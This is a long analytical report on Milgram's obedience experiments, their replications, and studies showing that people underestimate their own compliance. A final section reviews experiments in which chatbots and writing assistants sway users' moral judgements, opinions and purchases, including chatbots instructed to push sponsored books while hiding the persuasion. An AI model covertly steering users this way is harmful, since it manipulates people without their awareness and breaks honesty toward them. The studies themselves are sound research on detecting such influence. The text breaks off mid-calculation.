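The two groups differed most in whether they said they wanted to stop. Among people who refused, 98% said so at least once, as expected, since that is how most people refuse. But 19% of those who went to 450 volts had also said it. If these percentages held for the 1963 version, about 5 of the 26 obedient men and all 14 of the others said they wanted to stop, so roughly three in four of the men who said it did stop.

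"I can't do this anymore" was therefore a fairly good sign that someone would stop. Sighing, laughing and asking whether the learner was all right were much poorer signs, because both obedient and disobedient participants did these things. About four in five obedient participants never went further than that. Such a man could truthfully remember feeling terrible and objecting, and he could easily think of that as resistance, though he had pressed the same 30 switches as someone who felt nothing.

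### Why protest did not become refusal

These people would have lost nothing material by refusing. The experimenter had no power to punish them, and they had already been promised the money. In his 1963 article, Milgram listed 13 features of the situation that might explain the obedience or the strain, including Yale's reputation, the apparent fairness of the draw and the lack of time to think.

The shocks also rose in small steps. A teacher who refuses to give 165 volts has to explain, at least to himself, why 150 was acceptable a minute ago. No switch is much worse than the last, so there is no obvious place to stop. Before the real test, everyone had done a practice round that went up to 105 volts. Small requests may plausibly prepare people for large ones, but the 1963 experiment can't test this because every participant went through the same steps. Refusals clustered around the point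 when the learner pounded on the wall, which suggests that people needed something outside the sequence of shocks to make them stop.

Stopping was also harder than it sounds. To end the session by objecting, a teacher had to hold out against four replies in a row. If he gave way to any of them, the experimenter began again with "Please continue" the next time he balked. If a man had an 80% chance of standing firm against each reply, he would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of standing firm against all four. He could also have got up and left, as a few people did, but the experimenter never offered that option.

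The experimenter's replies gave people nothing to argue with. If a teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter answered that the teacher had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. In *Please continue*, David Kaposi went through 140 recordings and found that the experimenter used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined, and that it almost always worked. In one session, a woman gave the learner 405 volts and heard no scream, then read the next question and got no answer. She asked the experimenter whether he thought the learner was all right. "Please continue," he said, and after a silence she announced 420 volts.

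When the experimenter tried to reason with people, they tended to leave at once. Kaposi concludes that the small polite phrase was more powerful than the arguments. But the experimenter had less need to argue with people who were going along quietly. If he argued mainly with those who were already close to leaving, they would have tended to leave soon afterward even if his arguments made no difference.

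The experimenter also went well beyond the four official prods. In sessions Russell describes, he made up new prods, used the official ones out of order or pretended to go and check that the learner was willing to continue. In a later variation with women as participants, he pressed one woman 26 times to go on. Officially, a fourth refusal ended the session, but in practice it was harder to get out.

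Stopping would also have been awkward. Milgram thought that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" to the experimenter, according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025). The paper also cites Künstler's comparison of Milgram's variations. In those where people could stop without starting a confrontation, an average of 11.25% went to the end, compared with 54.61% in the others. The variations differed in other ways too, so awkwardness may not explain the whole gap.

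The telephone version gives more direct evidence. With the experimenter out of the room, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following instructions. They were evidently willing to disobey him but not to tell him so. In the ordinary version, he sat a few feet away and could see the switches, so participants could not disobey without him knowing.

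### Agents or followers

In his 1974 book, Milgram proposed that people can enter what he called an agentic state. People ordinarily direct their own actions and feel responsible for them, but under an authority they may come to see themselves as carrying out that person's wishes and hold that person responsible. This would explain how someone can protest and obey at once, since he can dislike what is happening without feeling that the decision is his.

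Some later experiments support part of this. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) that people who give someone real shocks feel less responsible and have less empathy for the victim's pain when they are following orders than when they are free to choose. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024), Akyüz, Marien and colleagues didn't need people to describe their feelings, and instead asked them to judge the time between an action and its result. The interval seemed longer when people had acted on an order than when they had chosen freely, which researchers take as a sign of feeling less in control of the outcome. These results show that orders weaken people's sense of control, but this could just as well be a consequence of obeying as a cause of it.

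Milgram's own data on responsibility fit the theory less well. After the sessions, he asked people to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, reply that people may blame themselves in hindsight for something they didn't feel responsible for at the time. That is possible, but it also means that these self-reports can't be used to support the theory.

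The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants went on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science he represented, an explanation they call engaged followership. They reject the idea that participants stopped thinking of themselves as responsible. In their account, a participant hears both the experimenter and the learner, and what he does depends on which of them he feels closer to. That would explain why the rate of obedience varied so much between versions of the experiment. Bringing the learner into the same room, for example, makes the participant feel closer to him.

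In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five of the variations with 14 professional actors, who had each developed a character but did not know what would happen in the experiment. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave higher shocks. But the researchers measured identification in interviews afterwards, so the actors may have been explaining their conduct to themselves, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made.

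Followers of this account also point to the fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on." It is the only prod that is plainly an order, and it reliably failed. In a 2011 analysis that FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* discusses, Burger, Girgis and Manning found the same pattern in a modern replication. The critics argue that if people were obeying orders, the clearest order should have worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority is effectively an order, and that telling people they have no choice provokes them because they know it is false. A simpler problem is that only people who had already rejected three prods heard the fourth, and they were the ones most likely to refuse whatever the experimenter said.

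Other findings count against engaged followership more directly. Grzyb and Dolinski report that people in one of their own recent studies obeyed just as often when the experimenter presented the task as a commercial marketing test as when he presented it as science. An archival study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy raises a different difficulty. As Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, they checked 136 recordings to see whether teachers carried out the memory test properly. Each shock was supposed to be part of a sequence of five steps:

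1. Read the question.
2. Judge the answer.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure correctly throughout. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming and could not have heard it, but they always pressed the shock switch. Participants who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed before stopping.

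Someone who was hurting a man for the sake of science would have had good reason to make sure he could hear the questions. But the comparison between the obedient participants and those who quit is weaker evidence than it looks. Violations became more common as the learner's protests grew and stayed common after he fell silent. The obedient participants spent much longer in those later stages, so their higher average may partly reflect when the others left. The recordings also can't show whether people rushed the test because they were anxious, because they forgot, or because talking over the screams made them easier to bear.

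The telephone version is hard to explain with either theory. People who had handed over responsibility would have had no reason to give weaker shocks in secret, and people committed to the research would not have spoiled the data. Those participants wanted both to spare the learner and to avoid a scene. This is closer to how Grzyb and Dolinski themselves describe the conflict elsewhere, as a wish neither to hurt the learner nor to disappoint the experimenter.

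### Replications that stop at 150 volts

No ethics committee would now approve the original procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a version that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner in Milgram's later baseline first demands to be let out. In that baseline, 33 of 40 people (82.5%) continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 went on to 450. In Burger's version, 70% were willing to continue. If they had gone on to 450 volts at the same rate as those 33, about 55% of all his participants would have reached it, but nobody can know whether that would have happened.

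In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a similar procedure with 80 people, and 90% pressed all ten switches. Grzyb and Doliński ran a newer version with another 80. Half only tested the learner, as in Milgram's experiments, and 90% of them went to 150 volts. The other half first taught him the material for about eight minutes, and 77.5% of them went to 150 volts. That difference could be due to chance. The experimenter also had to prod the second group more often, and chance is a less likely explanation for that.

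The researchers had told everyone at least three times, including in writing, that they could withdraw and keep their pay. So most people continued knowing they could leave, and the lack of a clear exit can't fully explain their obedience.

These experiments are less informative about people who protest but still obey. They stop at the point where the conflict in Milgram's sessions became severe, and in the 2025 version the learner cried out in pain but never asked to be released. At least half of the participants who only tested him needed no prodding. Burger and the Polish researchers also screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too stressful, and those people may have been more likely to refuse. The replications make it unlikely that obedience in the laboratory was peculiar to Americans in the 1960s, but they don't show how many people today would go on to 450 volts.

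### Did they believe it?

In 1968 the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland objected that participants might have guessed the shocks were fake, in which case they were only humouring the experimenter. They thought people would have realised, at least vaguely, that Yale would not let a volunteer come to serious harm. Some participants said as much afterwards, including one who figured the university would not cause itself trouble by really injuring somebody.

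Gina Perry and colleagues revived the objection in a 2020 study of unpublished data from Milgram's archive. They found that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). Perry concluded that the experiments are better evidence of empathy and defiance than of slavish obedience.

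Interviews that Milgram's team held straight after the sessions seem to support the same conclusion. Hollander and his colleague Jason Turowetz analysed 91 of them. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that 72% of the obedient participants said the learner was not really being harmed, while just under 60% said they had been following instructions.

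All of this evidence is what people said after they had obeyed or refused. A man who has just given what may have been a lethal shock has a strong motive to say, and perhaps to believe, that he never thought it was dangerous. Someone who refused has a motive to say the opposite, since sparing a suffering man is more admirable than refusing to press dud switches. Perry's correlation could therefore arise even if both groups had believed the same thing at the time. "Not really being harmed" is also a weaker claim than "not really being shocked", and it closely resembles what the experimenter had told the participants.

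Other self-reports suggest the opposite. In the 1963 version, the experimenter asked participants after the session how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, and the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. A man who had obeyed would not say this to excuse himself, although he might say it to be polite to an experimenter who seemed to want the shocks taken seriously. In a later questionnaire, 80.1% said they had thought the shocks were certainly or probably real.

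Scientific American cites the participants' distress as evidence that they believed they were hurting someone. One man later checked newspaper obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner. He could still fear this because Milgram did not tell most of his participants that the shocks were fake until long after their sessions. But distress alone doesn't prove that participants believed the shocks were real, because people who give shocks to a computer-generated learner in virtual reality also become stressed, although they know the learner isn't real.

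Even if Perry's result is correct, plenty of believers must have obeyed. Suppose that 35% of participants defied the experimenter, as in the 1963 version, and that a share b of them believed the learner was in pain. If believers were 2.5 times as likely to defy as everyone else, then

share of believers who defied = (2.5 × 0.35) / (1 + 1.5b)

If 80% believed, about 40% of the believers defied the experimenter and 60% obeyed. If only half believed, half of the believers obeyed. This calculation is only an illustration, because Perry's figure comes from many variations, not just this one. Still, disbelief could account for most of the obedience only if it was very common.

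In experiments with real shocks, participants have no reason to suspect a trick. Caspar has ordered about 800 volunteers to give such shocks, and only 27 refused. Her results show that people will hurt a stranger on request. The shocks were far weaker than 450 volts, though, so the results don't show that people would knowingly risk killing someone.

Russell and a colleague, Robert Gregory, argue that the dispute matters less than both sides suppose. Because of the wall between the rooms, no teacher could be certain the shocks were fake, so anyone who continued on a suspicion that they were was risking another man's safety. In the version with friends and relatives, one participant told the experimenter that he did not believe the shocks were real. The experimenter asked why, in that case, he didn't just continue and finish. "I can't take that chance," he said, and he refused to go on.

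## Why people overestimate how much they would resist

Most people who learn about Milgram's experiments believe they would have refused. When researchers have tested how people respond, both to orders to give electric shocks and to much more ordinary demands, far fewer have refused than people predicted.

Milgram collected the first forecasts himself. He described the procedure to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average, they expected about 1.2% to go to 450 volts, but 65% of his participants did. Psychiatrists at Yale made the same mistake, expecting refusal to be the most common reaction (Zdunek, 2022). The students and psychiatrists were predicting what other people would do, so a wish to flatter themselves can't explain the error.

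### How far people think they would go

Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute video that explained Milgram's procedure but left out the results. They then asked each viewer which switch the average participant around the world had pressed last, and which one they themselves would have pressed last. Eighty-nine of the viewers had already heard of the experiments.

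| Viewers | Own last shock | Average person's last shock |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of the experiments | 94 volts | 161 volts |
| Had heard of them | 111 volts | 203 volts |

Both groups showed the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above the average person on a desirable quality. Viewers also expected the average Russian or German to continue longer than the average Pole, and the average Englishman or Frenchman to stop sooner, but they thought they themselves would stop sooner than any of them.

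All these forecasts were far too low. The average participant in Milgram's 1963 version went to a little over 400 volts. Obedience was also high outside 1960s New Haven. In a 2017 Polish replication, 90% of participants went all the way to its 150-volt limit.

So people overestimated how much everyone would resist, and their own resistance most of all. Mercier argues that people exaggerate how easily others can be fooled, but they seem to underestimate how readily others obey.

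Mazzocco, Reitler and colleagues (2025), in *Milgram Shock-Study Imaginal Replication*, got almost the same forecasts from 414 adults online. Participants read an account that put them in the teacher's place, then said where they would stop on a scale from 1 (after the first shock) to 31 (never). According to The Jerusalem Post, they put themselves at about 7 on average (roughly 100 volts) and the average person at about 12 (roughly 180 volts).

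These forecasters had read, in the account reproduced in *Basic Instructions for Participants*, that the experimenter ends the study after a fourth refusal. Milgram's participants did not know this. Refusing four times is easier to imagine if you know that four is enough. This knowledge may therefore explain some of the gap between what the forecasters predicted and what the participants did, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference of 300 volts.

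Before making their predictions, a random half of the participants learned that 65% of people in the original study had gone to the end. This raised their forecasts for the average person but made no reliable difference to their forecasts for themselves. Even their forecasts for the average person can't have fully reflected the figure. If 65% go to the end, so does the typical person, and if everyone in the informed half had predicted that, the average forecast across both halves would have been at least 15, not 12.

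Bègue and colleagues found a similar pattern in two studies with 1,617 people, reported in *The blind obedience of others*. Participants imagined a biomedical task that ends in the death of an animal, and said they would stop earlier than others would. Those who knew about research on obedience expected other people to go further than those who didn't know about it did. Their expectations of themselves were no different in the first study, and in the second they expected to stop even sooner.

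There may be a real difference even though the Polish study found no reliable one. The Poles who had heard of Milgram put themselves 17 volts higher than the other viewers did, and put the average person 42 volts higher. Because there were so few of them, the difference between those two increases is just within the range of chance. People who have heard of famous experiments may also differ from others in education and many other ways. The American study avoids that problem by assigning people at random, and its result points the same way.

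### An interview, a request and a phone

Few people have been in a situation like Milgram's, so they might predict their behavior better in more familiar situations. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would walk out or confront him rudely.

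The researchers then advertised a job as a research assistant and interviewed 50 women who did not know they were in a study. In 25 of the interviews, the man asked the same three questions among more ordinary ones. All 25 women answered all three. Nobody walked out, told him off or reported him. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, but most of those waited until the end, when he invited questions.

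With a sample of only 25 women, the true share who would refuse could be as high as about 14%, but not 68%. A bigger weakness is that the women were not randomly assigned to imagine the interview or attend it. Those who attended had applied for a job and wanted it, while those who imagined it had nothing to lose. That difference may explain much of the gap, although the women imagining the interview were supposed to imagine wanting the job too.

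In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published a test of whether people would go along with a plainly unethical request. At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter asked each of 149 students to name a few fellow students. He described a sensory deprivation experiment in which six people in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had begged to stop, but he and his colleague had kept them in because letting them out would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the experiment on students, and he asked each student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the harm.

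The experimenter gave the student three minutes alone to think, then left them for seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting unethical research. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the procedure and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
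|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The real figures slightly understate how many complied, because nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also written his message. With those nine included, 83% of the students wrote it. Nobody prodded them or increased the demands in small steps, and they could have ended the matter by refusing once.

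The best evidence that people mispredict how they would respond to a request comes from an experiment that randomly assigned participants either to receive the request or to predict their response. For *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) brought 203 students into a laboratory one at a time. An undergraduate in ordinary clothes asked about half of them to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the undergraduate could take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". The other half sat in the same room, read the same words and said what they would do.

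Of the students who got the real request, 97.1% handed over their phones, but only 27.6% of the forecasters said they would. Because the two groups were alike on average, about 97% of the forecasters would presumably have handed over their phones too. About 72% of them predicted they would refuse, but at most 3% would have, so at least 96% of those who predicted a refusal were wrong. Allowing for sampling error, that share is still nearly nine in ten.

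The better-than-average effect was less consistent here. In this experiment, forecasters thought a "reasonable person" was even less likely to comply (14.1%) than they were. In a second experiment, forecasters thought a reasonable person was more likely to comply than they were. Forecasters may have taken the phrase to mean a sensible person rather than an ordinary one. In any case, people can badly overestimate their own resistance without thinking they are better than others.

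Unlike Milgram's participants, these students hardly protested. More than half gave up their phones without hesitating, and only two expressed unease or objected. Perhaps they did not mind, because they trusted the university or because the experimenter brought the phone back after a few seconds. Sommers and Bohns think it more likely that they felt unable to refuse, partly because many students who complied in the second experiment said that a reasonable person would have refused. Even if the students were happy to comply, the forecasters failed to predict that they would.

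Forecasts like these affect how people judge others. American police can search someone without a warrant if the person voluntarily consents, and the Supreme Court has asked whether a reasonable person would understand that they could refuse. A judge who answers by imagining the scene may make the same mistake as the forecasters. When Anita Hill accused the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas of sexual harassment in 1991, most people in several polls did not believe her. *Double Victimization* suggests that many of them asked themselves what they would have done, and could not imagine putting up with it in silence for so long.

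### Why the forecasts are wrong

One explanation is what psychologists call the hot/cold empathy gap, which means that calm people have trouble imagining how they will act when they are frightened, embarrassed or hungry. Sommers and Bohns describe an experiment by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues in which students said in advance whether they would dance on a stage. The students were more willing to dance beforehand than when the day came. Those who had just watched a frightening film predicted more accurately, presumably because they were already anxious.

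The harassment study fits this explanation well. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% some fear. Women who were asked equally odd but inoffensive questions, such as whether people found them morbid, were less afraid, so ordinary interview nerves don't explain the fear. The more afraid the harassed women were, the less they challenged the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while their anger had almost no relation to what they did. The women who imagined the interview had therefore predicted their behavior from an emotion that most of them would not have felt.

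People also overlook how hard it is to say no. Refusing to hand over a phone implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and most people find it awkward to imply that to someone's face. Bohns and her colleagues have had participants approach more than 14,000 strangers with requests such as vandalising a library book, and people found it harder to refuse than others expected. People complied less often when the request came by flyer or email. Someone put on the spot also has to find the words to decline (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024, *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*), while someone predicting their response only has to tick "no".

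The second phone experiment counts against another possible explanation, that forecasters thought refusing carried no penalty while the students who faced the request feared losing their payment. The experimenter told some students that they could refuse without affecting their participation or pay. This raised the share who knew they could refuse without penalty from 30% to 81%. With or without the assurance, forecasters and those who faced the request held much the same beliefs about the penalty. Yet 83.0% of the students who got the assurance handed over their phones, compared with 90.4% of those who did not. That drop could be due to chance, though with about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Among forecasters, the assurance if anything raised predicted compliance, from 12.2% to 30.4%.

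Awkwardness explains the Amsterdam results less well, since the students there had ten minutes alone and could have reported the experimenter anonymously. They still had to face him when he came back, but few chose to write nothing. Some said afterwards that they wrote because it was the task or was expected of them. People tend not to consider such reasons when they imagine being asked to do wrong.

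People predicting their own behavior seem to think more about their character than about the situation. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest that people who hear about Milgram's procedure ask how wicked someone would have to be to press the last switch, when they should ask what situation could get an ordinary person to press it. Someone who reasons this way will conclude from the 65% obedience rate that many people are worse than they had thought, and will see no reason to change their opinion of themselves.

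In principle, it can be reasonable to set aside a statistic about other people. A man usually knows more about his own character than about a stranger's. But his self-knowledge would have to be very good evidence. Suppose he knows that 65% of people obeyed and is still 90% sure that he would refuse. The odds of refusing are 35 to 65 for people in general and 9 to 1 for him, so whatever he knows about himself would have to be

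(0.90 / 0.10) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 17

times as common among people who refuse as among people who obey. The Amsterdam researchers gave their participants a questionnaire on six broad personality traits and found no reliable differences between those who obeyed, refused and reported. Only 35 people refused or reported, so they could have missed modest differences, but not a trait that separated the groups as sharply as that.

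People's self-image affects their forecasts, whether or not it affects their conduct. PsyPost's *New study on the Milgram experiment indicates agentic narcissists are aware* (2022) describes research in which communal narcissists, who pride themselves on being unusually caring, expected to quit earlier than their peers. Agentic narcissists, who pride themselves on things like power and ability, expected both themselves and their peers to go further. Their forecasts were closer to Milgram's results, though the researchers did not test how anyone would actually behave.

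Reasoning from values can also make people overestimate an influence. For example, some of Donald Trump's supporters wrongly predicted that they would stop supporting him if he were convicted. Like the people who said they would defy the experimenter, they may have expected to act on a principle more consistently than they did.

### Do people mean these answers as forecasts?

A sceptic could say that these people were stating ideals rather than predicting their own behaviour. A woman who is asked whether she would answer a sexist question may say what she thinks anyone ought to do, just as voters use questions about change to express support. If so, she might not live up to her ideal, but she has not misjudged herself.

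Researchers have tried to rule this out through their instructions. Woodzicka and LaFrance told the women to write how they thought they would react, "not how you think you should react". That probably helped, but the women may not have separated the two.

Forecasts about other people are better evidence against the objection. Grzyb and Dolinski asked a factual question about where the average participant had stopped, and the answers were still far too low. The American figures give a rough idea of how much of the error ideals could explain. Milgram's 1963 participants pressed about 27 switches on average. Forecasters guessed about 20 fewer for themselves and about 15 fewer for the average person. A wish to look good might explain the extra five, but most of the error remains when people predict what others would do and have no reputation of their own to protect.

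In police records that Sommers and Bohns used, Los Angeles officers had asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search their cars during six months of 2006, and all but three had agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess how many had agreed, and offered a dollar to anyone who came within three of the right number. The average guess was 65%. A minority of very low guesses pulled that average down, and half the guesses were above 80%, but only eight people won the dollar.

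*Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports three more experiments, in which researchers asked to read people's web search histories or look through their bags. In the first, 27% of people asked to predict their response said they would allow the search, but 92% of those who got the real request did. The gap persisted in a more representative sample and when the researchers paid for accurate predictions.

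The payment was for guessing how many other people would comply. The result shows that carelessness and politeness don't explain the low forecasts about others, but not whether people would predict their own behavior better if they were paid. To test that, researchers would have to pay people for a forecast about themselves and then put them in the situation. Sommers and Bohns used separate groups for the forecasts and the real situation in their first experiments, partly because they worried that making a prediction first would affect what people did. Someone who has just said "I would refuse" may refuse in order to be consistent.

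People who have just complied with a request still underestimate how many others will. In one of the later experiments, 94.6% of people agreed to the request. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024) reports that forecasters guessed on average that 43.8% would agree, while those who had faced the request themselves guessed 67.3%. Experiencing the pressure closed a little under half of the gap between the forecasters' guess and the actual rate. That supports the idea that calm people can't imagine the pressure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people who had felt it minutes earlier, nearly all of whom had given in, still thought about a third of the others would refuse.

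## What people notice when an AI influences them

The students who gave up their phones knew that someone had asked for them, but an AI system can influence people without asking for anything, for example by arguing one side of a question in reply to a neutral request. AI systems are also unusually well suited to experiments, because researchers can make the same system argue for either side, keep every word it produces, and question people minutes later about how it influenced them.

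### Moral advice from an early ChatGPT

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to Americans who then judged a trolley dilemma, the standard thought experiment about such a sacrifice. In one version, throwing a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers randomly assigned which advice each person read and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

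In the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it had argued against. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. People similarly expect advertising to influence others more than themselves.

The 80% who denied that ChatGPT had influenced them could all have been right. Nobody in the experiment judged the dilemma without advice, so the 38-point gap on the bridge dilemma combines the effects of advice in favour, which raised support, and advice against, which lowered it. On average, each piece of advice must have changed the judgement of at least 19% of its readers. The 20% who said they would have judged differently without the advice are enough to account for that minimum.

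The better evidence is the judgement each person believed they would have made without advice, which Krügel and colleagues worked out from the answers. People were assigned to groups at random, so these imagined judgements should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to think they would have favoured it anyway. As a group, people had adopted the view in the advice and believed they already held it. For ChatGPT's advice, the gap between groups was not detectably smaller in the imagined judgements than in the real ones.

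Some of the people who reported an influence may also have been wrong. Suppose 20% of each group in the bridge dilemma had followed ChatGPT's advice and correctly said so. Reversing their judgements would change 63% to 43% and 25% to 45%, which would almost eliminate the gap.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone who could not say afterwards what the advice was and who had given it. That rule would have excluded someone who favoured pushing the stranger although ChatGPT had advised against it, and who later misremembered the advice as agreeing with them. Excluding such people would leave too many participants whose judgements matched the advice they had read.

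Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar experiment in Japan and compared participants with a small group who had judged the same dilemmas without advice. Advice shifted judgements about the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma, where the American experiment had found a large effect. Japanese participants who said that ChatGPT had not swayed them about the bridge may well have been right.

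Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to the bridge dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* to find out why people followed the advice. They gave some participants ChatGPT's full answer and others only its verdict. Among the 1,269 people they analysed, those who saw only the verdict followed it just as readily as those who also saw the reasons. With reasons, 70% favoured pushing the stranger if ChatGPT advised it and 27% if it advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%.

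So a participant who said ChatGPT's argument had convinced them would have been citing something that made no measurable difference on average. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, although the words were identical and they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. The researchers suggest that people may follow the advice first and justify it to themselves afterwards, which resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

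### Autocomplete that takes sides

People who have just read a paragraph of advice know they were advised. When a program finishes their sentences, its influence is harder to separate from their own thinking, because the finished essay has their name on it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

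Several of the same researchers later studied what people noticed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). One group wrote unaided. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring testing, and could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

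The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded the opinions of the 1,097 participants weeks earlier. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested finishing the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

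On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without it. In the second experiment, their views had changed from their earlier answers, while the control group's had not. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the same arguments offered during writing, so the assistant did more than supply information.

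Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. That result is a little less certain, because these people chose not to accept suggestions and may have differed from the control group to begin with. But it suggests that having written every word yourself is a poor reason to rule out an influence.

About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". They were wrong, because the researchers had instructed the program to argue one side. Most also rejected the idea that it had affected their thinking or their arguments, but an average shift isn't enough to identify which of them were mistaken.

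Even so, many of the denials were probably false. Suppose 30% had admitted an influence. To account for the whole shift, each of them would have had to move about a point and a half on a scale that spans only four points, which is a lot for one short essay. If those who moved typically moved one point, nearly half of all participants must have moved.

The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changes people's opinions. One possibility they mention is that people work out what they think from what they have just written. If so, a writer who later examined their opinion would find several arguments for it but no memory of the assistant changing it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he knows where an idea came from.

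Williams-Ceci and her colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote their essays and told others right afterwards. Neither made a detectable difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Ignorance of the bias therefore can't be the main reason people's attitudes shifted. People can also know that a program is biased and still believe it didn't influence them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a medical image task in which a different kind of warning did help.

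### A chatbot that sells books

It is easier to count how many people an AI influenced from what they buy than from their opinions on a five-point scale. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the others.

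Chance also decided how participants shopped. Some used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of early 2026 and worked in one of four ways:

- It put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- It tried hard to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.
- It did the same, but participants knew in advance that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label marked them.
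- It tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.

Afterwards, participants said whether the recommendations had seemed biased. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of the books named by those who reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
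| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People picked sponsored books about as often with a neutral chatbot as with a search page, but more than twice as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive.

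More than three-quarters of the people who met the openly persuasive chatbot reported no bias. All of them were wrong about the chatbot, which was promoting a book throughout. They were not all wrong about themselves, since many chose a different book and others would have picked the sponsored one anyway. To find out how many it steered without their reporting any bias, we can apply the lower bound from the start of this report, using the neutral chatbot as the control:

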